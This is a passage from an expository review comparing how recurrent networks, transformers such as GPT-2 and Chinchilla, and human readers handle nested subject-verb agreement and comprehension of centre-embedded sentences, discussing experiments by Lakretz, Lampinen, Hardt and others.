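To test whether the mechanism they had found in one network was an accident of its training, Lakretz and colleagues repeated the search with Gulordava's Italian network and 19 more that they trained on the same text from different random starting weights. They chose Italian partly because an English plural verb has the same form as the infinitive, which makes that form much more frequent than the singular. The Italian network also did better than the English one on nested sentences.

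No single unit was decisive in Gulordava's Italian network. Removing the most important one, unit 815, lowered accuracy from 94 to 75 per cent on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun before the verb. The researchers then removed units cumulatively, starting with those that had mattered most individually. Average accuracy on these sentences across the 20 networks fell to chance after they removed two of the 1,300 units, and to about 10 per cent as they removed more. A network without its number units therefore defaults to the singular rather than guessing.

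In 19 of the 20 networks, the top unit had the same gate pattern as in English. Seven of these units stored both numbers, one as a positive value and the other as a negative one, whereas the English network had a separate unit for each. A few other units stored gender in the same way. Lakretz and colleagues did not look for syntax units in Italian, but inferred from the networks' success that similar ones must exist.

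More recent work on transformers has looked for number in patterns of activity instead of single units. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, broke down the activity of Pythia-70M, a small transformer, into learned features, patterns that can spread over many units. When they removed the plural features from a plural subject, the model produced singular verbs. Singular features had less effect, which suggests that the model marks only the plural. Two larger transformers gave similar results.

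### Why the inner verb should fail

The mechanism has an obvious weak point, which shows up in a Long-Nested sentence in the PSP condition, "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red":

1. At "keys", the input gate opens and the long-range mechanism stores a plural.
2. The gate closes and stays closed until "are", because the main dependency is still open.
3. "Man" arrives while the gate is closed, so only the short-range units register its singular number.
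4. "Cabinets" arrives, and the short-range units switch to plural.
5. When the inner verb is due, the long-range mechanism carries the plural of "keys" and the short-range units carry the plural of "cabinets". Nothing reliably carries the singular of "man", so the network should prefer "hold" to "holds".
6. The plural of "keys" is still in place when the outer verb is due, so the network should get "are" right.

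The English network has separate units for singular and plural, but unit 1150 closes the input gates of both, so the singular unit cannot store "man".

The failure occurs only when two dependencies are both long and open at the same time. In the Short-Nested sentence "The keys that the man holds are red", step 4 never happens, and the short-range units still carry the right number at the inner verb. These units compete with the long-range mechanism, so Lakretz and colleagues made no firm prediction for that verb. If the first dependency closes before the second opens, the long-range mechanism can handle them one after the other. The researchers varied the two conditions separately, which gave four constructions. The examples are translated from Italian.

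| Construction | Example | Predicted accuracy on the embedded verb |
|---|---|---|
| Short-Successive | The son says that the boy loves | Good |
| Long-Successive | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | Good |
| Short-Nested | The son that the boy observes avoids | No firm prediction |
| Long-Nested | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | Poor |

To extend this to people, Lakretz and colleagues had to assume that the brain also tracks grammatical number with a small, specialised set of cells. A unit in the network need not correspond to a single neuron. Lakretz, Dehaene and King (2020) review the idea in *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* and estimate that one unit could correspond to more than a million neurons.

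Two predictions follow for readers of sentences whose two subjects differ in number. Readers should make more agreement errors on the inner verb of a Long-Nested sentence than on its outer verb. They should also have more trouble with the inner verb in Long-Nested than in Short-Nested sentences.

The first prediction is surprising if distance makes agreement hard, because the outer subject is always further from its verb than the inner subject is from its own. Gibson's integration costs don't support the prediction either. By the counting rule used for the cat sentence, the integration cost in a Short-Nested sentence is three units at the outer verb and two at the inner verb, while in a Long-Nested sentence it is four at both.

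Part of the prediction was not new. Wagers, Lau and Phillips had reported in 2009, from self-paced reading experiments, that a noun outside a relative clause can disturb agreement inside it. Simulations of cue-based retrieval also produce longer processing times at the inner verb than at the outer one. The new part was an explanation, based on particular units in the network, of why the inner verb should produce more agreement errors. The evidence that the prediction came before the human experiment is the team's own account. *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, a later paper by Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), describes the experiment as inspired by the finding in the network.

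### The experiment in Milan

Lakretz and colleagues published the experiment in *Cognition* in 2021. The participants were 61 psychology students at the University of Milano-Bicocca, all native Italian speakers. Each was to read 540 sentences in two sessions on different days. A third of the sentences were correct, a third had one verb in the wrong number, and a third were fillers, many of which had other kinds of mistakes.

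The words appeared one at a time, each for a quarter of a second followed by a quarter-second blank, so the students could not look back at earlier words. They pressed a key as soon as they noticed a violation. At the end of each sentence they chose "correct" or "incorrect" and then saw "Bravo!" or "Peccato..." ("Too bad..."). Each session began with 40 practice trials, which used different words but included every type of sentence.

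The researchers counted an error whenever a student missed a wrong verb. They analysed false alarms on correct sentences separately, because a false alarm might concern either verb or something else. A student who guessed evenly would miss half of the wrong verbs, and one who tended to answer "incorrect" would miss fewer without being any better at agreement. The network's scores come from 4,096 sentences of each construction. For the successive sentences, the researchers tested both the network and the students only on the embedded verb.

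The main analyses cover the conditions in which the potentially misleading subject was plural, because people make more agreement errors with plural attractors.

| | Italian network | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded verb, successive sentences | Almost no errors | Few errors |
| Mismatched subjects hurt the inner verb more than the outer | Yes, in both nested constructions | Yes (Short-Nested p = 0.02, Long-Nested p = 0.008) |
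| Mismatched subjects hurt the inner verb more in Long-Nested than in Short-Nested | Yes (p < 0.001) | No significant difference |
| Inner verb in Long-Nested, mismatched subjects | Below chance | Slightly above chance (p = 0.028) |

Both the network's errors and the activity of unit 815 fit the derivation. In successive sentences, the unit's activity returned to baseline after the first verb and rose again for the second subject. In nested sentences, the unit kept the number of the outer subject until the outer verb, whatever came between. A general preference for one verb form cannot explain the errors on the inner verb, because those errors were plurals where the singular was correct, and the Italian networks are biased towards the singular.

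The English network fits this explanation less well. When Lakretz and colleagues tested it on Long-Nested sentences in 2022, it fell below chance on the inner verb in PSP and SPS. These are the two conditions in which both of the other nouns differ in number from the inner subject, so steps 1 to 5 explain both results. In Short-Nested sentences, though, it made more errors on the outer verb than on the inner one, the opposite of the Italian network, so long-range number units alone do not determine which verb will be harder.

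The readers' errors fit the first prediction, that inner verbs are harder, but not the second, that mismatched subjects cause more additional errors when the inner dependency is long. The second prediction was the more specific test because it depends on the division of labour between long-range and short-range units, whereas a retrieval account can also explain why inner verbs are harder. Readers made more errors on the inner verb when its dependency was long, but the effect of mismatched subjects was not significantly greater. That is weak evidence that length makes no difference to the mismatch effect.

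The readers' advantage over the network in Long-Nested sentences is also uncertain. Lakretz and colleagues call it marginal. Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, found no clear sign of it when readers first met the hardest sentences after practice.

A separate comparison is consistent with the original result. *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement in humans* (2023) reports that people and a neural language model were both sensitive to how close a misleading noun was to the verb. The model's accuracy dropped to chance when the verb agreed with the wrong noun beside it, while people mostly avoided the error.

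The human errors also count against feature percolation, an older theory of agreement in which a noun's number can travel up the tree structure of a sentence and interfere with the number of the subject. In nested sentences the misleading noun is the outer subject, which is higher in the tree than the inner clause, so its number would have to travel down. The two subjects are also far apart in the tree, which should make interference rare. But the error rate on the inner verb was higher than earlier Italian experiments had found for a noun in a prepositional phrase, where the distance is shorter.

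One reviewer suggested that the network had failed because it had seen too little text. Lakretz and colleagues replied that it had seen 80 million words, more than the roughly 30 million a child hears in the first three years, and that Long-Nested sentences are rare for people too. But the students were 23 years old on average, so at the same rate they would have heard up to 230 million words, and they had presumably read a good deal as well.

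### Networks trained on deep nesting

If a training text rarely has two long dependencies open at once, a network has little to gain from learning to store both. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, therefore trained networks on artificial languages in which deep nesting was common. Each sentence had a noun and a verb that agreed in number. With a fixed probability, another sentence appeared between them, which could contain another in the same way. A second probability controlled the number of filler words, so the researchers could vary length without changing nesting depth.

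They trained six kinds of recurrent network, including two with a built-in stack, on a million words of each language. They then tested the networks on up to ten nested pairs, with as many as 32 filler words between one noun or verb and the next.

All six kinds of network handled longer gaps than those in their training sentences, at least when there was little nesting, but none handled deeper nesting. Networks trained on sentences up to depth five (five noun-verb pairs, or level 4) failed at greater depths. The LSTMs with a stack were almost perfect at the depths they were trained on but also failed beyond them, so a built-in stack is not enough for a network to learn a rule that it can apply at any depth.

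On sentences nested more deeply than those in its training data, the LSTM trained on the deepest and longest sentences still did well on the outermost verb and the innermost ones but failed on those in the middle. Larkin and Burns's listeners also remembered the outer and central pairs best, and English readers overlook a missing middle verb. Level-2 sentences are so rare that the human participants were also working beyond the depth they normally meet, which strengthens the parallel.

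In that LSTM, a single unit carried the grammatical numbers of three nested nouns at once. The latest noun shifted the unit's activity by a large amount, and the earlier ones made smaller differences within that range. This complicates the argument from limited storage, because a network with only one unit for long dependencies isn't necessarily limited to storing one number. Lakretz and colleagues answer that this code is fragile, since noise easily hides the small differences that represent the earlier nouns. Their tests support this. The unit kept three numbers distinct when two filler words separated the items, but with twelve filler words it lost the outer number even when there were only two to store.

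The limit in the Italian network may therefore depend on what its training text required as well as on the number of units. Lakretz and colleagues also say that the capacity of these networks reflects the corpus. That brings their explanation closer to Christiansen and Chater's, in which experience sets the limit on nesting.

### One dependency or two

Lakretz and colleagues suggest that readers and the network may differ only in degree. The network can hold only one long dependency at a time, whereas people may be able to hold two but not three. They cite sentences such as "The fact that the employee who the manager hired stole supplies worried everyone", which people find demanding but can understand. This sentence has two long dependencies, between "fact" and "worried" and between "employee" and "stole". The third, between "manager" and "hired", is short because the words are adjacent.

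But the level-2 cat sentence also has two long dependencies. In "The cat that the dog that the girl owned chased meowed", "cat" is far from "meowed" and "dog" is far from "chased", while "girl" is next to "owned". A reader with room for two long dependencies should manage this sentence, but most readers can't. In their 2020 review, Lakretz and colleagues counted the dependencies of such a sentence in the same way, and used the network's single place for a long dependency to explain why people lose the middle one. That explanation no longer works if people have a second place.

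The review acknowledges that counting long dependencies cannot explain why the sentence about the employee is easier. The words themselves may matter, as they do in the network. The LSTM's error rate was 22 per cent higher on "The boy that the mother likes is smiling" than on the same sentence with "she" in place of "the mother", though both versions have one long and one short dependency. People also find nested sentences easier with a pronoun. Cue-based retrieval theory explains this by the two subjects being less similar.

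A fixed number of places is also hard to reconcile with Frank and colleagues' finding that Dutch readers noticed a missing verb in Dutch but not in English. The proposal can fit this finding if the number of places depends on experience with each language, but then it no longer predicts that everyone fails at three. The Italian experiment could not test that prediction because none of its sentences had more than two long dependencies. With three, readers should fall below chance on one of the inner verbs, as the network did with two.

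## Transformers on the same agreement task, without and with examples

In 2021 Lakretz and his co-workers reported that transformers have trouble with one combination of singular and plural nouns when two long dependencies are open at once. This is unexpected, because a transformer keeps a vector for every noun and so has no obvious counterpart to the storage limit that explains the recurrent network's errors. In 2024 Lampinen showed that most of this trouble disappears if the model is first given two correct sentences.

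### Three added words

The preprint, *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), covered four transformers. The version published in 2022, retitled as a question, covers eight. Lakretz and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, two sizes of RoBERTa, from the same year, and two Italian models. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, while RoBERTa is a masked model, which learns to fill in blanks and can use the words on both sides. The main test sentences were now in English, and the models received each one with no text before it.

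On Short-Nested sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are red", GPT-2 made almost no errors on the inner verb at any size. The largest version, GPT-2 XL, was also close to perfect on the outer verb. The three smaller versions had error rates of up to 20 per cent on the outer verb when the two subjects differed in number.

Adding a three-word phrase, such as "near the cabinets", turns these into Long-Nested sentences. On the inner verb, all four sizes of GPT-2 fell below chance in the PSP condition ("The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red") but stayed above chance in the other seven conditions. On the outer verb, they were above chance in all eight. The abstract describes the result more broadly, as a drop below chance on long embedded dependencies, and Lappin (2026) repeats that description in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*.

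RoBERTa did worse. It fell below chance in both PSP and SPS, as the English recurrent network had.

Anonymous reviewers suggested testing a second language, but the two Italian models performed too poorly to show much. Even in Short-Nested sentences, they fell below chance on the outer verb when the subjects differed in number. They did reasonably well on the inner verb, which directly follows its subject, so the test itself worked. Lakretz and colleagues think the models had too little training.

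### The plural bias

Almost all the English models made more errors when the correct verb was singular. The Italian recurrent networks had the opposite bias. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the models favour the unmarked verb form, the one without a special ending. This is the plural in English ("hold", against "holds") and the singular in Italian. The English plural form is also more frequent because it has several other uses, which could produce the same bias.

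Similarly, plural attractors mislead people more than singular ones do. Lakretz and colleagues note the resemblance, but it may be a coincidence limited to English, because researchers have also found the human effect in Italian, where the networks show the opposite bias.

The bias toward plurals explains part of the PSP result. PSP and SPS swap singular and plural, so a model misled only by the surrounding nouns should do equally badly on both, but GPT-2 fell below chance only where the correct verb was singular. The bias can't be the whole explanation, though, because RoBERTa failed on both.

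### Two or eight examples

Lakretz and colleagues also contributed their sentences to BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models. Even GPT-3, which is much larger than GPT-2, did no better than chance on the PSP condition there. Lampinen objected that the comparison with people was unfair. Unlike the models, the students had 40 practice trials in each session and feedback after every sentence, and they knew that they were in an experiment and should answer correctly.

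Lampinen tested Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model of 2022, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same text. He put either two or eight correct sentences before each test item, and wrote three different prompts of each length. This is one of the eight-sentence prompts, with the construction of each sentence beside it:

| Sentence in the prompt | Construction |
|---|---|
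| The scientist researches neuroscience. | One clause |
| The computer that the children build is fancy. | Short-Nested, SP |
| The doctors that the bicyclists by the tree visit are old. | Long-Nested, PPS |
| The dancer that the choreographers talk to is talented. | Short-Nested, SP |
| The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable. | Short-Nested, PS |
| The dogs eat meat. | One clause |
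| The magician that the journalist interviews is mysterious. | Short-Nested, SS |
| The singers that the violinist accompanies are popular. | Short-Nested, PS |

The matching two-sentence prompt has only the sentences about the computer and the chairs. The test item, for example "The actors that the boy behind the daughters", follows on a new line. The model scores a point if it assigns a higher probability to "interrupts" than to "interrupt". None of the prompts contains a PSP sentence or shares a noun, verb or preposition with the test items.

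The table gives the percentage of errors on the inner verb of Long-Nested sentences. The letters show whether the outer subject, the inner subject and the attractor, in that order, are singular (S) or plural (P). The table omits SPP and PPP, where error rates stayed below 2 per cent.

| Model and prompt | SSS | SSP | PSS | PSP | SPS | PPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, no prompt | 25 | 72 | 41 | 92 | 15 | 9 |
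| Chinchilla, two examples | 4 | 8 | 6 | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| Chinchilla, eight examples | 4 | 8 | 6 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 7B model, two examples | 6 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 8 | 1 |
| 7B model, eight examples | 5 | 11 | 10 | 22 | 10 | 2 |

With two examples, both models made fewer errors than the students' average in every condition. (Lampinen describes Chinchilla's errors with eight examples as below 10 per cent throughout, which doesn't match the 15.8 per cent for PSP in his own table.)

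In the top row, Chinchilla's errors on PSP sentences fall from 92 to 41 per cent when the attractor becomes singular, but only to 72 per cent when the outer subject does. So the attractor, the noun right before the verb, misleads the model more than the outer subject does, and a plural attractor is enough to make the model do worse than chance.

Without a prompt, Chinchilla also failed on the outer verb, making errors about 75 per cent of the time when the outer subject was singular and the inner one plural. GPT-2 had stayed above chance on that verb. Chinchilla is much larger and more capable than GPT-2 and is unlikely to know less about agreement, so this result supports Lampinen's suspicion that a test without context measures something besides grammatical knowledge.

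### Harder sentences

Lampinen then kept the eight examples and made the sentences harder in two ways. Adding two more plural phrases after the attractor, such as "by the bushes in the woods", raised Chinchilla's errors in the PSP condition from 16 to 20 per cent. The other change added a level of embedding by putting a new plural noun at the front, so that the test item about the actors begins "The people whom the actors that the boy". Errors on the innermost verb then rose to 39 per cent, but stayed below 10 per cent in every other condition.

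Lampinen infers that the model relies more on sentence structure than on distance, because a noun at the front, far from the verb, misled it more than nouns right beside the verb. His materials don't quite support this. The nouns he added beside the verb were things like bushes, benches and ponds, which cannot interrupt anyone, while the nouns he added at the front were all people. Word meaning alone could explain the difference.

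He also points out that 39 per cent is still lower than the students' error rate on the easier PSP sentences. But no people were tested on the deeper sentences in this task, and his figures cover only the innermost verb. In level-2 sentences, English readers lose track of the middle verb.

### The students' first encounters

Lampinen obtained the data from the Milan experiment and looked at how the students did on the first sentence of each kind after practice. In the PSP condition, they missed 54 per cent of the wrong inner verbs. They had already completed 40 practice trials, but none included a PSP sentence with a wrong verb.

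With one answer from each of the 55 students who completed the experiment, the true rate could plausibly lie between 40 and 67 per cent. The data therefore give no evidence that people beat chance on a first encounter, but they don't rule out a modest ability.

If the students were near chance at first and slightly above it overall, they may have learned during the experiment. They made fewer errors as they saw more PSP sentences, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). Each student saw only five PSP sentences with a wrong inner verb, so a real learning effect could easily have gone undetected.

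Even at their worst, the students did about as well as guessing, whereas Chinchilla without a prompt chose the wrong verb nine times out of ten. Matching the conditions properly would also require testing people with no practice, which no one has done.

The pattern of errors is better evidence than the totals of whether models and people handle these sentences alike. The next table shows the percentage of errors for the students' first encounters and for Chinchilla with eight examples, in the four conditions where the two subjects differ in number.

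| | PSP | PSS | SPS | SPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, inner verb | 54 | 62 | 27 | 40 |
| Students, outer verb | 35 | 18 | 25 | 29 |
| Chinchilla, inner verb | 16 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Chinchilla, outer verb | 21 | 17 | 9 | 9 |

The students made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer verb in all four conditions, as Lakretz and his co-workers had predicted from their recurrent network. The examples raised Chinchilla's accuracy above the students', but the model then made more errors on the outer verb in all four conditions. The 7B model with eight examples made many more errors on the inner verb when the outer subject was plural, but showed no consistent difference otherwise.

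The students also differed from Chinchilla in which noun misled them most. When all three nouns were singular, the students missed 15 per cent of the wrong inner verbs. A plural attractor raised that to 33 per cent, and a plural outer subject raised it to 62 per cent. In Chinchilla without a prompt, the attractor had the larger effect. The students' percentages are imprecise because they come from single answers by 55 people, but noise alone is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 30 points between the two effects.

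### Why only the hard conditions need a prompt

Without a prompt, Chinchilla already did well on plural inner subjects. If it needed context in order to recognise the task, one might expect it to need that context everywhere. Lampinen answers that a fixed preference for one response does little harm when the sentence clearly supports the right verb, and a lot of harm when it doesn't. A simplified version of his argument is

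$$\ln \frac{P(\text{correct verb})}{P(\text{wrong verb})} = s \pm b$$

where *s* is the support that the sentence gives to the correct verb and *b* is a constant preference for plurals. The preference counts in favour of a plural verb (plus) and against a singular one (minus). Suppose *b* is 1.5. In an easy sentence with *s* = 4, the wrong verb gets 8 per cent of the probability if the correct verb is singular and 0.4 per cent if it is plural. In a hard sentence with *s* = 1, the figures are 62 and 8 per cent. The same bias is almost invisible in the easy sentence, but makes the model choose wrongly in the hard one.

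Averaging the two mirror-image conditions roughly cancels this bias. Without a prompt, Chinchilla had an error rate of 92 per cent in PSP and 15 per cent in SPS, which averages to 53 per cent. On this reading, the high error rate in PSP reflects near-chance performance plus a preference for plurals, rather than a systematic tendency to follow the wrong noun.

The same average falls to about 16 per cent with two examples and 10 per cent with eight. If the examples had only removed the preference for plurals, both conditions would have ended up near 50 per cent, so the examples must also have strengthened the influence of the correct subject.

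Lampinen also offers the explanation that an unprompted model may be imitating the grammatical mistakes people make in long sentences online, but his own search of the training text makes this unlikely. He searched for sentences of the form "The ... that the ... near the ...", allowing any nouns and verbs and three other prepositions, and found 181 matches. Of the 50 he read, 43 were actually nested, and at least 7 of those contained clear errors, some in agreement. A model trained on such text would still assign the correct verb a higher probability, because most of the writers used the correct verb.

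### Whether examples reveal an ability or teach one

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) introduces the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model which fails a test must lack the competence being tested. Models often fail because experimenters ask them for an explicit verdict on grammar instead of comparing probabilities. Lakretz and colleagues compared probabilities, which rules out that cause, but their test lacked context. A model trained on the internet has to predict how a lone fragment continues without knowing whether it comes from a textbook, a joke or a hurried forum comment.

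*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) draws a different lesson from Lampinen's work. It cites Chinchilla's failures as a sign that even large models learn narrow rules or increasingly complex heuristics instead of fully general rules.

The two-sentence prompt is the best evidence that the model already had the ability. It contains 16 words, no attractor and no long inner dependency, and reading it doesn't change the model's weights. It also doesn't indicate whether "boy" is singular or plural in the test sentence, so the model must use the test sentence and what it learned in training to match the verb to "boy".

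The examples don't need to be nested either. Lampinen wrote an eight-sentence prompt with only successive dependencies, such as "The magician says that the journalist is nice", and then replaced its sentences with nested ones one at a time. Errors in the PSP condition fell gradually as he replaced more sentences, but they were already well below both chance and the students' rate when the prompt had no nested sentences. The control isn't perfect, because one of the successive sentences contains "the bicyclists by the tree visit", where the verb has to agree with "bicyclists" across the attractor "tree".

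Instructions alone did much less. A line that announced a study of language comprehension and asked for correct grammar barely changed Chinchilla's errors. A line presenting the sentences as examples from Noam Chomsky reduced errors in every condition, though the model's accuracy stayed below chance in PSP. A longer, more complicated version of the study announcement gave results in between, so part of the Chomsky line's benefit may come from its style rather than from the mention of a linguist.

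Other results suggest that the model also picks up something specific from the examples. Lampinen shuffled sentences from his three prompts into new prompts, without balancing singulars and plurals. When most of the nested sentences in one new prompt had a singular outer subject and a plural inner one, Chinchilla did noticeably worse on test sentences with the opposite arrangement. If the prompt only signalled that correct sentences would follow, the order of singulars and plurals in it should have made no difference.

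More examples helped Chinchilla with the inner verb but made it somewhat worse at the outer one. In PSP sentences, where the correct outer verb is plural, its errors on that verb rose from 4 per cent without a prompt to 6 per cent with two examples and 21 per cent with eight.

Lampinen did not run an obvious further control, which is to keep the example sentences but put their verbs in the wrong number. If accuracy still improved, the model would be responding to the type of sentence; if it collapsed, the model would be copying the agreement it had just seen. On the existing evidence, the examples mostly bring out an ability that training had already produced, and also shift the model's predictions about which nouns and verbs will be plural.

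Chinchilla's training data contained few of the hard cases. All 50 of the sentences that Lampinen read began with a singular noun, and 40 began with "The fact that the". In such sentences the meaning often shows which noun goes with which verb; for example, a fact cannot listen. Searches of the web text in the training data found neither the test items, with any combination of their nouns and verbs, nor the deeper pattern. The text dates from 2020, before Lakretz and his co-workers released their sentences. The searches would miss sentences with other prepositions or extra adjectives, so they show that plural-first Long-Nested sentences are rare, but the training data may still contain some.

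Lampinen acknowledges that defenders of the older idea of competence can blame any failure on the test. His own argument carries the same risk, because if some other prompt might always have worked, no result could show that a model lacks an ability. His experiments largely avoid this problem because he did not tune the prompts, tried several, and gave the models less help than the students had received. The results support a claim about what the models can do in a suitable context, which is separate from what they predict without one. Without one, Chinchilla strongly prefers plural verbs.

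### What remains unmatched

The students were tested in Italian and the models in English. This difference affects the PSP condition, where the correct inner verb is singular. English models are biased against singular verbs and Italian models towards them, so a PSP sentence is not equally hard for a model in the two languages.

The tasks differ too. The students saw a wrong verb and had until the end of the sentence to object, while a model is tested before any verb appears. In their Italian study, Lakretz and colleagues describe how this difference could produce different kinds of errors. According to one retrieval account, readers predict the number of the verb and search their memory only when the actual verb violates the prediction. A reader who meets "hold" after "the man near the cabinets" may then retrieve "keys" or "cabinets" by mistake and accept the verb. This error comes after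 a correct prediction, so a test that compares two probabilities before the verb cannot detect it.

For practice, the students judged correct and incorrect sentences and learned after each one whether they had been right, while the models read a few correct sentences and got no feedback.

### Later models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the Long-Nested test on a model from 2025 or 2026. Lappin's June 2026 review still contrasts the results of Lakretz and his co-workers with Lampinen's and cites nothing later on these sentences. He concludes that language models are now better than people at agreement, and attributes this to their far better access to earlier words. That may explain why a prompted model outperforms the students, but it doesn't explain the effect of the prompt, since Chinchilla had the same access to the test sentence with and without examples.

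The closest recent experiment is in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026), which uses relative clauses like those in Short-Nested sentences. It compares the surprisal of several transformers at the inner verb with the reading times that Wagers, Lau and Phillips collected in 2009, and finds that the models do not account for the human pattern. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) includes sentences nested up to level 3, but it looks for their structure in the models' internal activity and does not test the choice of verb. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tests agreement across a prepositional phrase or a relative clause, but it uses the Pythia models of 2023 and does not include the Long-Nested construction.

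The results for GPT-2 and Chinchilla therefore describe past models. A 7-billion-parameter model of Chinchilla's generation beat the students after reading two sentences, so there is little reason to expect a current model to fail when given examples. It is unknown whether current models still show the plural bias without examples, and whether they make more errors on the inner or the outer verb.

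## Comprehension questions about deeper nesting

Agreement tests cannot show whether a model can identify who did what to whom. Three studies from 2025 tested this directly with comprehension questions about sentences at nesting level 2 and deeper. Their main results seem to conflict. GPT-4 and GPT-5 score nearly perfectly in two of the studies, but in the third every model gets steadily worse as depth increases. Much of the disagreement depends on which clause the question is about.

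### The innermost clause and the next one out

Hardt built his sentences from seven nouns, five transitive verbs and a few endings such as "is happy", and left out the word "that". One of his level-2 sentences is "The teacher the student the driver saw hit is happy". The question "Who saw who?" is about the innermost clause, and the answer is "the driver saw the student". The question "Who hit who?" is about the next clause out, and the answer is "the student hit the teacher". Hardt counted a response as correct only if it matched the expected wording exactly.

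In late 2024 he gave 200 such sentences at each level to four models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In the last three rows, some nouns have an adjective.

| Question | Solved examples in the prompt | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innermost clause | 0 | 100 | 50 | 38.5 | 19.5 |
| Innermost clause | 5 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 84.5 |
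| Next clause out | 0 | – | 16.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Next clause out | 5 | – | 90.5 | 98 | 41 |
| Next clause out | 25 | – | 99.5 | 100 | 84 |
| Next clause out, some adjectives | 0 | – | 4.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Next clause out, some adjectives | 5 | – | 99.5 | 74 | 26 |
| Next clause out, some adjectives | 20 | – | 87 | 99 | 60 |

Without examples, GPT-4 answered every question correctly at level 1 but did worse than people at levels 2 and 3. The nine respondents in Hardt's informal survey answered 89 per cent of questions correctly at level 1, 61 per cent at level 2 and 53 per cent at level 3. With five examples, GPT-4 did far better than the respondents.

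Examples did not help every model. Given five examples, the larger of two Llama 3 models from Meta scored 9.5 per cent on the innermost clause at level 4, down from 45.5 per cent without them. The smaller one scored almost zero even at level 1, with or without examples. It probably failed to use the required wording, since a model of that size should be able to understand a sentence like "The teacher the student saw is happy". For the weaker models, exact matching may therefore have measured how well they followed the format as much as how well they understood the sentences.

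GPT-4's score of 1.5 per cent at level 3 is well below chance, since picking two different nouns at random would succeed 8 per cent of the time. Hardt sorted ten errors from each of several settings. When GPT-4 had no examples and the question was about the next clause out, most of its wrong answers at levels 2 and 3 had both nouns wrong. An example would be "The driver hit the student", which gives "hit" the two nouns nearest to it. When GPT-4 made errors about the innermost clause, it nearly always named the right subject, which comes directly before the verb, but the wrong object.

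### Counting nouns instead of words

Hardt added the question about the next clause out because a model can answer the question about the innermost clause with a simple shortcut. Every noun in his basic sentences has only "the" before it, so the answer is always in the four words before the verb. The adjectives also help prevent shortcuts, because a model can't find the answer by counting back a fixed number of words if "the happy teacher" can replace "the driver".

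But a model could still answer by counting nouns. All the examples in a prompt have the same level as the test sentence, and presumably they ask about the same clause. Suppose the nouns at level 3 are teacher, student, driver and girl. The answer about the clause just outside the innermost one is always the third noun (driver), the verb from the question and the second noun (student). Adjectives don't change that order. A model that learned the pattern from the examples could answer every question without working out which verb belongs to which noun.

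The scores don't show whether GPT-4 did this. On the next clause out, it often did better at level 3 than at level 2, which is odd if depth makes the task hard. At level 4 it scored 43.5 per cent with 20 examples, 84 with 25 and 69 with 30. A model that followed the grammar or reliably counted nouns shouldn't need 25 examples.

If one prompt mixed questions about different clauses, a model could not answer them all by picking words from the same two positions. It could still learn that the verbs take the nouns in reverse order and apply that rule to any sentence of this form. A stricter control would change the grammar but keep the order of the nouns and the order of the verbs. In "The teacher the student that saw the driver hit is happy", for example, the student saw the driver instead of the driver seeing the student. Hardt acknowledges that all his sentences use one kind of relative clause.

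This leaves Hardt in a weaker position than Lampinen was in the agreement tests, because Lampinen's prompts left out the hardest combination of singulars and plurals. Hardt thinks the examples helped GPT-4 understand the task, but he also considers that GPT-4 may simply have been good at learning from examples. His experiment can't show which explanation is right.

### Plausible and implausible sentences

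Madhusudan and colleagues gave their models no solved examples, though the instructions did mention that the sentences were centre-embedded. Their test, CenterBench, has 360 sentences, with 30 plausible and 30 implausible ones at each of levels 1 to 6. Six questions about every noun make 9,720 in all. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", they include these:

| Group | Question | Expected answer |
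|---|---|---|
| Who did what | What did the dog do? | bark |
| Who did what | Who startled the dog? | the mailman |
| Structure | How many distinct entities are in the sentence? | 2 |
| Structure | What did the entity that was startled do? | barked |
| Causes | What series of events led to the dog's action? | the mailman startling the dog |
| Causes | What is the consequence of the mailman's involvement? | the dog barked |

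The three models that answered without reasoning first were DeepSeek-V3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Averaged over all six questions, their accuracy fell gradually from about 80 per cent at level 1 to between 24 and 52 per cent at level 6.

Nesting explains only part of that. At level 1, Claude answered 99 per cent of the who-did-what questions about plausible sentences correctly, but only 45 per cent of the causal ones. It understood the sentences, so something else makes the causal questions hard. At level 6, Claude still answered 81 per cent of the who-did-what questions about plausible sentences correctly.

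With implausible sentences at that level, it was right 43 per cent of the time. Madhusudan and colleagues made these sentences by giving each noun a verb that suits the next noun, and the last noun a verb that suits the first. In "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied", the bicycle taxis, the airplane whistles and the train pedals. Averaged over models and questions, accuracy on plausible and implausible sentences was similar at levels 1 and 2, began to diverge at level 3, and differed by more than 9 points by level 6.

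Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that models stop using structure and rely on meaning as sentences get deeper. If a model relied on grammar alone, plausibility should make no difference, so the gap between plausible and implausible sentences shows that meaning has an influence. But its size depends partly on how they built the sentences. In an implausible sentence, the verb that suits each noun belongs to a different noun, which can mislead the model. The verbs are also longer. One level-4 sentence ends in "read rights to lectured to delivered mail", where even finding the boundaries between the verbs takes effort. Neutral sentences like Hardt's, in which any of the people could have hit any other, would have shown how much of the gap comes from plausible sentences helping the model and how much from implausible ones misleading it.

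### Claude's 26.8-point gap

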